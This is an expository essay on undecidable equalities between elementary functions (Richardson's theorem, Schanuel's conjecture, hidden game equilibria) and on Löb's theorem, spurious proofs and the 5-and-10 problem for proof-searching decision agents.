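A given formal system can also fail to prove an individual equality that is true. Poonen points out that, if the standard axioms of set theory prove only truths about integers, one could in principle write down a polynomial equation that has no integer solution, though the axioms do not prove this. The corresponding F is never negative and so equals |F|, but the axioms do not prove this equality either, because they would then also prove that the equation has no solution.

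### How the list of functions shrank

Richardson's class contains eˣ and ln 2 because Hilbert's tenth problem was still open in 1968. Richardson had to start from the 1961 result about equations with unknowns in the exponent, and he needed eˣ and ln 2 to write 2ˣ as the elementary function e^(x ln 2). In 1970 Matiyasevich showed that polynomials are enough, and B. F. Caviness observed the same year that eˣ and ln 2 were no longer necessary.

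Wang proved in 1974 that the existence of a zero remains undecidable for functions built only from 1, π, x and sin x, as Laczkovich (2025) recounts in *Schanuel’s conjecture and the roots of elementary functions*. Wang's proof includes π because it uses sin πx to pick out the integers. Laczkovich (2003) removed π by using sin x instead of sin πx in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*.

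The 2003 paper also limits how deeply functions may be nested. It allows only sums, differences and products of integers, x, sin xⁿ and sin(x · sin xⁿ), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The functions sin(x · sin xⁿ) appear because the coordinates of the curve in the proof are x sin x, x sin x³ and so on, and the function L takes the sine of each of them. Laczkovich later described this class as the smallest known to have an undecidable zero problem.

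### The objection to absolute value

Richardson's theorem was somewhat controversial among people writing programs to do algebra. Joel Moses, who wrote an early program for symbolic integration at MIT, said this was because Richardson had included the absolute value among the permitted functions (cited in Corless, Norman and colleagues, 2025, *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975*). The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so it may seem out of place beside smooth functions such as sine and the exponential.

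The absolute value is hard to exclude because other familiar functions can produce it. Square roots do, since √(x²) = |x|. In the abstract of a talk titled *Elementary functions*, Laczkovich writes that equality is undecidable "at least if arcsin x counts" as elementary. Arcsine, the inverse of sine, appears on most calculators, and it also produces absolute values, since cos(arcsin(cos u)) = |sin u| for every u. If division is also allowed, we can set u = f/(1 + f²), which always lies between −½ and ½ and has the same sign as f. Then sin u and cos(arcsin(cos u)) are the same function exactly when f is never negative.

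The objection still has some merit. A function built only from numbers, x, sine and the exponential is *analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. If an analytic function is zero on some interval, however short, it is zero everywhere. By contrast, F − |F| can be zero over an interval billions of units long and still be nonzero farther along, where F is negative.

Without such functions, one can test whether f is zero everywhere by checking that f and finitely many of its derivatives are zero at a single point. A program can work out how many derivatives are needed. For example, let f = sin² x + cos² x − 1. Then f(0) = 0, and the terms of the derivative, 2 sin x cos x − 2 cos x sin x, cancel for every x, so f is 0 everywhere.

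This leaves the problem of deciding whether particular numbers, such as f(0), are exactly zero. There is a method that does this if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true, so equality is probably decidable for Richardson's original functions without the absolute value. The questions about negative values and zeros are still undecidable without it, since the proof of their undecidability never uses it.

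For some classes of functions, equality is decidable without assuming any conjecture. Laczkovich considers functions built from rational numbers, x, sin xⁿ and cos xⁿ by addition, subtraction and multiplication. One can put such a formula in a standard form by multiplying it out and replacing every cos² xⁿ with 1 − sin² xⁿ until no cosine appears to a power higher than one. Laczkovich proves that each function has only one standard form, so two formulas define the same function exactly when their standard forms match.

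Developers of algebra software cannot always choose such a convenient class. A program that simplifies formulas must constantly check whether an expression is zero, for instance before dividing by it. Corless and colleagues write that, because of the undecidable cases, such programs must sometimes rely on heuristics, which still cause difficulties.

### Where sine is absent

Alfred Tarski found a method that decides every statement about real numbers written with addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical words such as "and" and "not", and the phrases "for every real number" and "there is a real number". The method, which he published in full in 1951, removes these phrases one at a time until only a comparison between particular numbers is left. For instance, "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes the condition b² ≥ 4c, which no longer contains x.

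With this method a program can determine whether any polynomial, in any number of variables, is ever negative or ever zero. The method still works if we add the absolute value, because a comparison is enough to define |x|, which is x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. The absolute value makes equality undecidable only in combination with a function like sine.

Deciding whether a polynomial equation has real solutions is easier than deciding whether it has integer ones, even though there are many more real numbers, because no formula in Tarski's language defines the integers. A polynomial in one variable that is not zero everywhere has only finitely many zeros, so they cannot include all the integers, whereas the zeros of sin πx are exactly the integers.

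Real exponentials do not pick out the integers either, because a function built from numbers, x and the real exponential has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Tarski asked whether a decision method still exists when eˣ is added to the language. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie gave one in 1996, but it depends on Schanuel's conjecture.

The complex exponential is different because its values repeat whenever z grows by 2πi, so e^z − 1 has infinitely many zeros, and the ratios between them are exactly the rational numbers. To pick out the integers among the rationals, take any z with e^z = 2. Then e^(zx) is 2ˣ, which is rational, when x is an integer, but it is not rational when x is a fraction such as ½. Andrew Adler used these facts in 1969 to show that no method can decide whether a list of functions built from the complex exponential has a common zero.

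### Schanuel's conjecture

Poonen gives an example that shows why exponentials cause difficulty even without sine. Choose three rational numbers r, s and t, and ask whether

e^(e^r) + e^s + t = 0

If the sum is not zero, calculating enough digits will show this. If it were exactly zero, every digit would be 0, and calculating more digits would never settle the question. Settling it would require a proof that some unexpected identity between the numbers holds, or that none can.

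Stephen Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, would rule out unexpected identities of this kind. It applies to complex numbers x₁, …, xₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only if every multiplier is zero. According to the conjecture, at least n of the numbers x₁, …, xₙ, e^x₁, …, e^xₙ are then algebraically independent, which means that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients equals zero at those numbers.

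For n = 1 and x₁ = 1, the list is 1 and e. The number 1 satisfies a polynomial equation with rational coefficients, x − 1 = 0, so the conjecture implies that e satisfies none. Charles Hermite proved this in 1873. For n = 2, take the numbers 1 and πi. Their exponentials are e and −1, so the conjecture implies that no such equation connects e and π. In the 1998 article *What is a closed-form number?*, Chow notes that nobody had yet proved this, or even that e + π satisfies no such equation.

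The conjecture also answers the question about r, s and t. Suppose r is not zero. Then r and e^r are linearly independent, so the conjecture implies that at least two of the numbers r, e^r and e^(e^r) are algebraically independent. Since r is rational, these two must be e^r and e^(e^r). But e^s is a rational power of e^r, so if the sum were zero, a polynomial equation would connect e^r and e^(e^r), which contradicts their independence. If r = 0, the sum is e + e^s + t, which is not zero because e satisfies no polynomial equation with rational coefficients. So if Schanuel's conjecture is true, the sum is never zero, and a computer that calculates enough digits will always find its sign.

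Richardson later turned this idea into a general test for numbers. Chow describes a procedure that takes an expression built from exponentials, logarithms and algebraic operations and determines whether its value is zero. The procedure always finishes if Schanuel's conjecture is true, but it might run forever on some expression if the conjecture is false. Any answer it gives is correct in either case. Other algorithms also need the conjecture to guarantee that their answers are correct, and Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues survey both kinds in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*.

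The conjecture appears to be still open in late 2026. *Raising to powers on the unit circle* (August 2026) states it as a conjecture, alongside a related theorem that James Ax proved for power series instead of numbers. A proof would make the algorithms of Macintyre, Wilkie and Richardson unconditional. It would not change Richardson's 1968 theorem, because the functions in that theorem encode the halting problem regardless of how numbers such as e and π are related.

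### Sine without deep nesting

Whether a method can decide if a function built with sine has a zero depends largely on what may appear inside the sine. Laczkovich studies functions built by adding, subtracting and multiplying integers, sin xⁿ and cos xⁿ, so x appears only inside a sine or cosine, and only as a power. In 2003 he found an unconditional method for deciding whether such a function is ever positive. In 2025 he showed that, if Schanuel's conjecture is true, there is also a method for deciding whether such a function has a zero.

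Even simple cases of the question about zeros involve number theory. Consider 2 + cos x + cos x². Since a cosine is never below −1, the sum is zero only if both cosines equal −1. This requires x to be an odd multiple of π and x² to be an odd multiple of π too. If x = (2k + 1)π and x² = (2n + 1)π, then

π = (2n + 1)/(2k + 1)²

That is impossible because π is irrational, so the function has no zero. A program that decides such questions would have to rely on something equivalent to this fact about π. Plotting the function would not help, because its values come arbitrarily close to zero.

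The situation is less clear if x may also appear outside the sines and cosines. Take

(x² + 1)(2 + cos x + cos x²) − 1

This is negative somewhere only if 2 + cos x + cos x² falls below 1/(x² + 1) for some x. 2 + cos x + cos x² gets arbitrarily close to zero, but 1/(x² + 1) also shrinks as x grows, so whether this happens depends on how closely certain fractions approximate π. Laczkovich thinks even Schanuel's conjecture is probably too weak to settle questions of this type for the whole real line.

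Laczkovich proves, however, that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, there is a method for deciding whether such a function has a zero in any given interval with rational endpoints. On a bounded interval, a computer can calculate the function's lowest value as precisely as one likes. The only remaining difficulty is telling a value that is exactly zero from one that is merely tiny, and the conjecture helps with this. On the whole line, a dip can also lie beyond any point that the search has reached. The undecidable functions contain sin xⁿ inside another sine, which lets such distant dips mark the solutions of any polynomial equation.

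## What undecidable equalities mean for an agent

Richardson's theorem rules out a method that decides every equality, but any particular equality may be easy or hard to decide. An agent can face a hard one when it tries to predict what a program, possibly the agent itself, will return, or when it compares the utilities of two actions.

### From an output to an equality

The construction behind Richardson's theorem also works with "returns 1" in place of "halts". It turns the number of a program B into a polynomial equation that has an integer solution exactly when B returns 1, and then turns that equation into a function F. F falls below −1 somewhere if B returns 1, and is above 1 everywhere if it doesn't. So F = |F| exactly when B never returns 1.

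A computer could carry out every step of this translation, though the formulas become long. In *Dynamical System Where Proving Chaos Is Equivalent to Proving Fermat's Conjecture* (1993), da Costa, Doria and Furtado do Amaral wrote out the polynomial for Fermat's last theorem, which states that xᵐ + yᵐ = zᵐ has no solution in positive whole numbers when m is greater than 2. They needed 20 extra unknowns to express "v is the kth power of u" as a polynomial equation. Fermat's equation contains three powers, so the full polynomial has 67 variables: x, y, z and m, one variable for each power, and 60 extra unknowns. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem soon afterwards, which also settled the corresponding statements about elementary functions.

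Even a short program can lead to an equality that is hard to decide. *The complexity of proving chaoticity and the Church–Turing thesis* (Calude, Calude and Svozil, 2010) gives a program of 39 simple instructions, or 540 bits, that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Deciding whether it ever finds one requires settling Goldbach's conjecture.

### A true equality that S does not prove

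Fermat's last theorem was hard but provable. To get an equality that is true and has no proof in S, let B search for a proof about itself, as Fenner's program R does, and return 1 if it finds one:

```
def B():
    me = GetSelf()
    for text in all_texts():
        if is_proof(text, me, "never returns 1"):
            return 1
```

S must be able to express statements about real functions here, so let S be the standard axioms of set theory.

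The argument about R assumed that S is sound, but this one needs only that S is consistent. If S proved "B never returns 1", B would find the proof and return 1. S would then also prove, from the record of the run, that B returns 1, and so would be inconsistent. Since S is consistent, B searches forever, and "B never returns 1" is true.

Let F be the function for this B. Since B never returns 1, F = |F| is true. The translation from programs to functions can be formalized in S, so a proof of F = |F| in S would give a proof in S that B never returns 1. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove F = |F|, even though this is a true equality between two elementary functions.

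The equality holds if and only if S is consistent. If S were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including "B never returns 1", so B would return 1 and F would dip below zero. S can prove this equivalence but, by Gödel's second theorem, cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who trusts S can add "S is consistent" as an axiom and derive the equality in a few lines, but the stronger system has its own unprovable equality. Poonen notes that a computer could work out the polynomial equation behind such an example from the program that generates the axioms.

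A consistent but unsound system can prove the opposite. S with the added axiom "S is inconsistent" proves that B returns 1, and therefore that F(x) is negative for some x. It also proves, for each particular rational x, that F(x) is positive, because a finite calculation shows this. An agent that relied on this system would believe that F is negative somewhere, although no search could find such a point.

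### An agent that halts

B's behavior is unprovable because B never halts. If an agent A halts, the record of its run shows whether A returns 1, and so whether F = |F| for A's function F. The same is true of a version of B that stops after a million texts and returns 0, once it has finished.

Such an agent would find its output much more quickly by running the program than by studying F. If the agent returns 1, the integers that solve its equation encode the whole run, and F dips only in a tiny region that may lie extremely far out on the line.

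Undecidable equalities do not prevent an agent that acts from finding out what it does. They can still affect its deliberation if an action's outcome depends on a program that might never stop, or if the agent must compare utilities that are hard to calculate.

### Utilities that are real numbers

Slepnev's proof-searching agent has to rank the utilities in the theorems it finds. This is easy if the utilities are 10 and 5, but they could also be real numbers defined by formulas. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a LessWrong post by the user Karl, points out that the agent then relies on a hidden assumption that it can compare these numbers to find the highest. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Slepnev's agents were meant to make precise.) No general method decides whether two real numbers defined this way are equal.

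Another difficulty, which Karl mentions, is that real numbers have no standard form that covers them all, as rational numbers do (3/4, for example). A description of a number may even refer to the agent's action. Suppose U returns 3 if A takes action 1 and 5 if A takes action 2. Let r be the number that equals 3 if A()=1 and 7 otherwise. S proves "if A()=1 then U()=r" and "if A()=2 then U()=5", and both theorems are true. But r is smaller than 5 if A takes action 1 and larger than 5 if A takes action 2, so the agent cannot rank the two utilities without knowing what it will do. Karl proposes that the agent look for rational lower bounds on its utility instead of exact values.

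### Which numbers an oracle can compare

Karl discusses an agent with access to an oracle, and the post states that equality of real numbers is undecidable even with the oracle. Whether this is right depends on how the agent receives the numbers.

Suppose each number comes with a program that calculates it to any required precision. For two such numbers, x and y, one can write a program that calculates both to within 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, and stops once the estimates are too far apart for x and y to be equal. This program halts exactly when x and y differ, so a halting oracle can determine whether they do. If the oracle finds that the program halts, the agent can run it to see which number is larger. For numbers of this kind, a halting oracle is therefore enough to compare them, and the claim in the post is wrong.

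The claim is right for numbers with arbitrary definitions. For example, let x be 1 if a certain program keeps printing digits forever, and 0 otherwise. This definition provides no way to calculate x. A method that could decide, for any such x, whether it equals 0 would also decide which programs keep printing forever, a problem strictly harder than the halting problem.

What the agent learns also depends on what it asks the oracle. Slepnev's agent asks it whether S proves a statement. Let z be 2⁻ᵏ if B returns 1 after k steps, and 0 if B never returns 1. Running B for n steps is enough to calculate z to within 2⁻ⁿ. If S is sound, z is 0, but S proves neither that z is 0 nor that z is positive, so an agent that asks only about proofs does not learn which is true. An agent that asks the same oracle whether B halts learns at once that z is 0.

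### Near ties and approximation

If two utilities are exactly equal, it does not matter which action the agent takes. An undecidable equality is a problem only if the agent must settle it before acting. In the comments on Karl's post, Nesov suggested that the agent calculate a range for each action's utility and act once the ranges no longer overlap. This rule finds the best action if all the utilities differ, but in an exact tie the agent would wait forever. For instance, √2 + √3 and √(5 + 2√6) are the same number, so their ranges always overlap.

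An agent that accepts a small loss can avoid the problem. Suppose it estimates the utility of each of two actions to within 0.005 and takes the action with the higher estimate, or either one if the estimates are equal. The chosen action is worth at least its estimate minus 0.005. The other action's estimate is no higher than the chosen action's, and its utility is at most 0.005 above its estimate. So the agent loses at most 0.01 compared with the best choice.

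For example, suppose one action yields a utility of e^π (about 23.1407) and the other yields π + 20 (about 23.1416). Estimates to within 0.005 might put them in the wrong order, but the agent would then lose only about 0.0009. The rule works for any finite number of actions, and the agent can reduce the maximum loss by calculating more digits, without ever having to determine whether two utilities are equal.

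### Payoffs that jump

The rule fails if the agent cannot calculate the utilities even roughly. Suppose action 1 has utility 10 if a function F of Richardson's kind is ever negative and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always has utility 5. If F is negative anywhere, a long enough search will find a point where it is. While the search has found no such point, the utility of action 1 could be either 0 or 10, and more searching may not narrow this down. Either wrong choice loses the agent 5 units of utility.

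No program can avoid this mistake in every case. A program that always chose correctly would take action 1 exactly when F is negative somewhere, and so would solve the halting problem. Knowing the payoff to within 4 would be enough to choose correctly, so no program can reliably estimate it even that precisely.

Discounting removes the difficulty. Suppose a program runs in the background, and action 1 is worth 10 × 2⁻ᵏ if the program halts after k steps and nothing if it never halts. If the program is still running after 11 steps, action 1 is worth less than 0.005, which the agent can treat as zero without knowing whether the program will ever halt.

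If the world is a program, the payoff that jumps between 0 and 10 also cannot occur in quite this form. U would have to return 0 when F is never negative, but no program can recognise every such case. U could search for a negative value of F and return 10 on finding one, but if there is none, U would never return anything. The agent would then be choosing between a sure 5 and a search that might not end. If U always halts and returns fractions, the agent can rank the payoffs by simple arithmetic, and its only difficulty is working out what each action leads to.

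### Games with hidden equilibria

Economists usually describe payoffs with mathematical formulas instead of programs, which allows jumps of this kind. In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. A strategy may be random, such as taking each of two actions with probability one half. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium.

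Tsuji, da Costa and Doria (1998), in *The Incompleteness of Theories of Games*, used Richardson's construction to show that there are finite games whose equilibria cannot be proved to be computable. The construction makes it possible to write a formula for a number that is either 0 or 1, without revealing which. Da Costa and colleagues had given a recipe for such a switch in 1993. For the function F above, it has three steps:

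1. Let C(x) = (|F(x)| − F(x))². This is zero wherever F is not negative, and positive wherever F is negative.
2. Let K be the integral of C(x)e^(−x²)/(1 + C(x)) over the whole line. The factor e^(−x²) keeps the integral finite. K is zero if F is never negative, and positive otherwise.
3. Let θ be the sign of K, which is 0 if K is zero and 1 if K is positive.

If F is the function for B, then θ is 0, but S does not prove this. A small two-player game shows how such a switch can hide an equilibrium. One player chooses the row, Up or Down, and the other chooses the column, Left or Right. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

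| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 1 − c | 1, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0, c |

For any c strictly between 0 and 1, this game has exactly one equilibrium. In it, the row player chooses Up with probability c, which makes Left and Right equally good for the column player. The column player chooses Left half the time and Right half the time.

Now let h be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. No program can calculate all the digits of h, because it would solve the halting problem. Let

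c = θh + (1 − θ)/2

Since θ is 0, c is ½, and in equilibrium both players toss a coin. But S cannot prove that the equilibrium is computable. S proves that if θ were 1, the probability of Up would be h, which is not computable. So if S could prove that the equilibrium is computable, it could also prove that θ is 0, and hence that B never returns 1.

The result of Tsuji and colleagues applies to formal theories of games ranging from the theory of finite sets to elementary calculus. In *Can economic systems be seen as computing devices?*, Bartholo, Cosenza and colleagues (2009) discuss it alongside a similar result about competitive markets and ask what it might mean for real economies.

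### Whether the difficulty lies in the description

One can reply that the difficulty comes from the formula for c, which contains an unprovable statement, and not from the game itself. With ½ in place of c, a student can find the equilibrium in a minute. The same trick would work in any subject that uses numbers.

Work on mechanics supports this reply. The mathematician Morris Hirsch asked in 1985 how to tell from the form of a system's equations whether the system is chaotic. Da Costa and Doria proved in 1991 that no general method exists. With Furtado do Amaral, they then described a mechanical system for which proving a typical form of chaos is equivalent to proving Fermat's last theorem. Calude and colleagues obtained the same result without Richardson's theorem, in a proof that uses almost no mechanics. They multiplied the energy formula of a chaotic system by a quantity that is 1 if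 a statement holds and 0 if it fails, multiplied the energy formula of a free particle by 1 minus that quantity, and added the two. If the statement is true but unprovable, the sum equals the chaotic system's formula, but set theory does not prove this equality.

Richardson's construction still adds something because it hides the switch in ordinary formulas. An economist could refuse to consider payoffs such as "5 if Goldbach's conjecture is true", but it is harder to exclude every switch built from sines, absolute values, integrals and signs, since all of these have legitimate uses. Some undecidability results in physics do not depend on such a switch between two ready-made systems. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes undecidability in collections of quantum particles and in classical systems such as ocean currents.

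Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, proves that every finite game with computable payoffs has a computable equilibrium, but that no single program finds one for every such game, even when given programs that calculate the payoffs. A game with one player and two actions shows why. Action 2 has payoff 0. Action 1 has payoff 2⁻ᵏ if a program M returns 1 after k steps, −2⁻ᵏ if M returns 0 after k steps, and 0 if M never returns anything. Suppose some program, the solver, could find an equilibrium of every finite game with computable payoffs. Let M run the solver on this game and calculate the probability it assigns to action 1 to within 0.1. M returns 0 if the result is above one half, and 1 otherwise. If M returns 0, action 1 has a negative payoff, so its equilibrium probability is 0, but the solver assigns it at least 0.4. If M returns 1, action 1 has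 a positive payoff, so its equilibrium probability is 1, but the solver assigns it at most 0.6. Both cases contradict the assumption that the solver finds an equilibrium, so no such solver exists.

M is the contrary agent again, but here it causes only a small loss. If M takes 100 steps, the wrong action lowers the payoff by less than 10⁻³⁰. This agrees with Prasad's result that approximate equilibria are computable. If the payoffs are rational numbers, a program can also find exact equilibria, because Tarski's method applies to the polynomial inequalities that define them.

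With infinitely many actions, a mistake can again lose the agent a lot. *Computability of Nash Equilibrium* describes a game in which two players have infinitely many actions and a program calculates every payoff, but no program can determine whether a given pair of actions is an equilibrium. A one-agent example shows how this can happen. Suppose action n has a payoff of 10 if a certain program halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. The agent can calculate the payoff of any single action exactly. Action 0 has a payoff of 0, so it is a best action only if the program never halts, which no general method can determine. An agent that wrongly chooses action 0 gets 0 when it could have had 10.

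Some statements about games that don't involve programs are also independent of set theory. Fey's *An Undecidable Statement Regarding Zero-Sum Games* considers games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and asks whether both players could expect to lose. They could if the continuum hypothesis is true, because the numbers from 0 to 1 can then be put in an order in which only countably many come before any given one. Each player picks a number, and whoever picks the later one in this order wins 1 from the other. Whatever number a player picks, almost all the numbers the opponent might draw at random come later, so each player expects to lose 1. Under a different assumption that is also consistent with set theory, no game of the kind Fey defines has this property. Unlike the equality F = |F|, the statement that such a game exists does not become provable if we add the axiom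 that set theory is consistent.

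## Löb's theorem and proofs that make themselves true

An undecidable equality can leave an agent without a proof it needs. The opposite problem is that S sometimes proves that an agent will do something only because the agent would act on the proof. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Many papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied agents of this kind, cite this result in pure logic. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that they do so because the theorem shows in a simple form what happens when an algorithm reasons about its own output as one more fact about the universe.

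### A sentence that asserts its own provability

One proof of Gödel's first theorem uses a sentence that means "I am not provable in S", which S does not prove if it is consistent. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether S proves the sentence "I am provable in S". This sentence is true exactly when S proves it. Neither case is contradictory, so the answer is not obvious.

Löb showed that S proves the sentence. Georg Kreisel had pointed out in 1953 that the answer depends on how the sentence expresses provability, so Löb listed three conditions that the usual definition meets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the more general theorem now named after him to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

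Write □P for "S proves P", and → for "if … then". The three conditions are:

- If S proves P, then S proves □P. A proof is a finite text, and S can check it.
- S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). If S has a proof of "if P then Q" and a proof of P, joining them gives a proof of Q.
- S proves □P → □□P. This is the first condition again, but now S itself proves that it holds.

Löb's theorem states that if S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

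Anyone who trusts S accepts □P → P for every P, since it only means that a proof of P in S would make P true. S itself proves it only for statements that it proves anyway. If S does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, for example, it does not prove "if S proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" either. (This also makes it hard for an agent to trust proofs that its successors will find.)

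### The proof, line by line

Assume that S proves □P → P. Let L be a sentence that means "if I am provable in S, then P". L can refer to itself for much the same reason that a program can contain its own code, and S proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* then comes down to ten lines, each of which S proves:

1. L → (□L → P). This is half of the equivalence.
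2. □(L → (□L → P)). S has proved line 1, so by the first condition it proves that line 1 is provable.
3. □L → □(□L → P). By the second condition, a proof of L together with the proof of line 1 would give a proof of "□L → P".
4. □L → (□□L → □P). By the second condition again, a proof of "□L → P" together with a proof of □L would give a proof of P.
5. □L → □□L. By the third condition, if L is provable, then □L is provable too.
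6. □L → □P. Lines 4 and 5 together show that if L is provable, so is P.
7. □L → P. This combines line 6 with the assumption that □P → P.
8. L. Line 7 is what L asserts, so the other half of the equivalence gives L.
9. □L. S has now proved L, so by the first condition it proves that L is provable.
10. P. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Only line 7 uses the assumption. If L meant "if I am *true*, then P", a similar argument would prove any P with no assumption. This is Curry's paradox. It does not arise in S because S's language cannot define truth for its own sentences.

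### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since S refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent to "S does not prove 0 = 1", which means that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proves that it is consistent, it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent S does not prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S proves □P → P, and let T be S with the added axiom that P is false. T then proves that S does not prove P. T is inconsistent exactly when S proves P, so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T is inconsistent, and therefore S proves P.

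### An agent that does whatever it proves it will do

The following agent searches for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one:

```
def A():
    me = GetSelf()
    for text in all_texts():
        if is_proof(text, me, "returns 1"):
            return 1
```

If S proves "A()=1", the agent will find the proof and return 1. S can prove this from the agent's code, so S proves □(A()=1) → A()=1. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A()=1", so the agent returns 1.

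The prediction is correct, but it gives no reason to think action 1 is good. The argument doesn't involve the world program U, so the agent would return 1 even if that led to the worst possible outcome. If the code had 2 in place of 1, the agent would return 2 for the same reason.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives the example of someone who will kill themselves if they can prove that they will, and will otherwise drink coffee. Löb's theorem implies that they will kill themselves. The mistake is to treat a proof that one will do something as a reason to do it, which is easier to see here than in an agent that compares utilities.

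### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the world as a program that returns 10 if A()=10 and 5 if A()=5. The agent follows these instructions:

- For a limited time, search for proofs in S of statements of the form "if A()=5 then U()=x, and if A()=10 then U()=y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
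- If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
- Otherwise return 10.

This looks sensible, since the agent takes the 10 unless it has a proof that the 5 is better. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5. Let P be the statement "if A()=5 then U()=5, and if A()=10 then U()=0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose S proves P.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, and returns 5. **(This step depends on how the agent searches.)**
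3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A() is not 10, so the second half of P, which begins "if A()=10", is true as well.
5. S can verify steps 1 to 4 from the two programs, so S proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

The proof of P is a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but the statement "if the agent takes the 10, the result is bad" is true only because the agent will not take the 10.

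This agent is in effect the one that obeys predictions. From the code of U, S also proves "if A()=10 then U()=10". Given P, U() would have to be both 0 and 10 if A() were 10, so A() is not 10. Since this agent always returns 5 or 10, P amounts to "A()=5". The agent therefore returns 5 if it proves that it will return 5.

Experience would not correct the mistake, because the agent expects 5 dollars and receives 5 dollars.

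### Whether the agent finds the proof that exists

Step 2 moves from "S proves P" to "the agent finds a proof". For the agent above, the order of the search does not matter, because the agent keeps searching after it finds a proof that favours the 10. But it only searches proofs up to a certain length, so the step needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

The order does matter for an agent that acts on the first proof it finds in favour of either action, because step 2 then also requires S to prove that no proof in favour of the 10 comes earlier. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that S has no general way to prove this, and that the usual argument confuses "provable" with "found by this search". The post adds that making the agent look only for P repairs the step, but that such an agent is biased towards the 5 from the start and, with no time limit, could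 never take the 10.

The objection is right about agents that stop at the first proof. If such an agent tries short proofs first, it takes the 10 in this world, because the proof from the code of U is very short. Löb's theorem therefore does not show that every agent that searches for proofs takes the 5. But Demski and Garrabrant's agent accepts any proof that the 5 is better and takes the 10 by default, so it is not rigged in the way the post describes.

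That default also explains why the argument does not work equally well for the 10, which several readers asked about in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), a web version of the same material. Let Q be the mirror image of P, "if A()=10 then U()=10, and if A()=5 then U()=0". A proof of Q does not make the agent return 10, because the agent returns 10 only if it finds no proof in favour of the 5. To get from "S proves Q" to "A()=10", S would have to prove that it does not also prove P. If it proved both, it would be inconsistent, and S cannot prove its own consistency.

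In the same discussion, Demski points out that every search has some order, so every agent of this kind favours one action or the other. When theorems are about the program that runs the search, changing the order can change which of them are true. People who build theorem provers usually treat the theorems as fixed and the search as a way to reach them.

### A proof finder that misleads the agent

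Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten agents like Slepnev's. Slepnev, again writing as cousin_it (2012), gave a worked example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The example avoids the question of order by separating the agent from the search.

The agent A receives a text as input. If the text is a valid proof that some action is best, A takes that action; otherwise it decides in some other way. A program Q supplies the text, so the agent's action is A(Q()). The world returns 5 if that action is 1, and 10 otherwise.

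The proof has to be about what A does when it receives that same proof. A proof cannot contain a full copy of itself, because it would have to be longer than itself, so it refers to the program Q that produces it. Let X be the statement "if A(Q())=1 then U()=5, and if A(Q()) is not 1 then U() is at most 5". Q searches all texts until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof.

If S proves X, then Q finds a proof and passes it to A. A checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1, so U returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because A(Q()) is 1. S can verify all this, so by Löb's theorem S proves X. The agent therefore gets 5 when it could have had 10.

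Q stops only when it finds a proof of X, so X is provable exactly when Q finds a proof of it. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Nesov wrote that Q is dangerous because it ignores the natural proofs and accepts only a spurious one, and because the agent acts on what Q finds. Slepnev concluded that an agent cannot safely rely on every source of valid proofs, because valid proofs can lead it to any action.

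### Whether such agents are contrived

Nobody would build Q on purpose, but Slepnev showed how something similar could happen by accident. Suppose U carries out a long calculation before it returns 10. The natural proof that the other action is better must then cover the whole calculation, which makes it long. The spurious proof that action 1 is best stays about the same length, because it shows that the calculation never runs. A designer might reasonably make the search start with the actions that seem to have the shortest proofs, and the search would then find the spurious proof first.

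A spurious proof can also lead the agent to the right action. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, action 1 would be the better choice, and the agent might take it because of that proof. Good test results would therefore not show that the agent's reasons were good.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 workshop, examines which designs are vulnerable. An agent that only wants to reach a fixed level of utility is not vulnerable. Suppose it takes an action only after proving in S that the action would yield at least 7. If it then takes the 10, the first half of "if A()=10 then U() is at least 7" is true, so U() is at least 7 as long as S is sound. The agent never relies on a claim about an action that it does not take, but it has no reason to look for anything better than 7.

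Agents that compare actions do rely on such claims. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one available, but Fallenstein shows that the problem still arises for an agent with a fallback action, which it takes unless it proves that another action is better. This is a natural design for an agent with limited time, and the agent in the 5-and-10 problem is an example. Demski recalls that someone once seriously proposed a similar agent.

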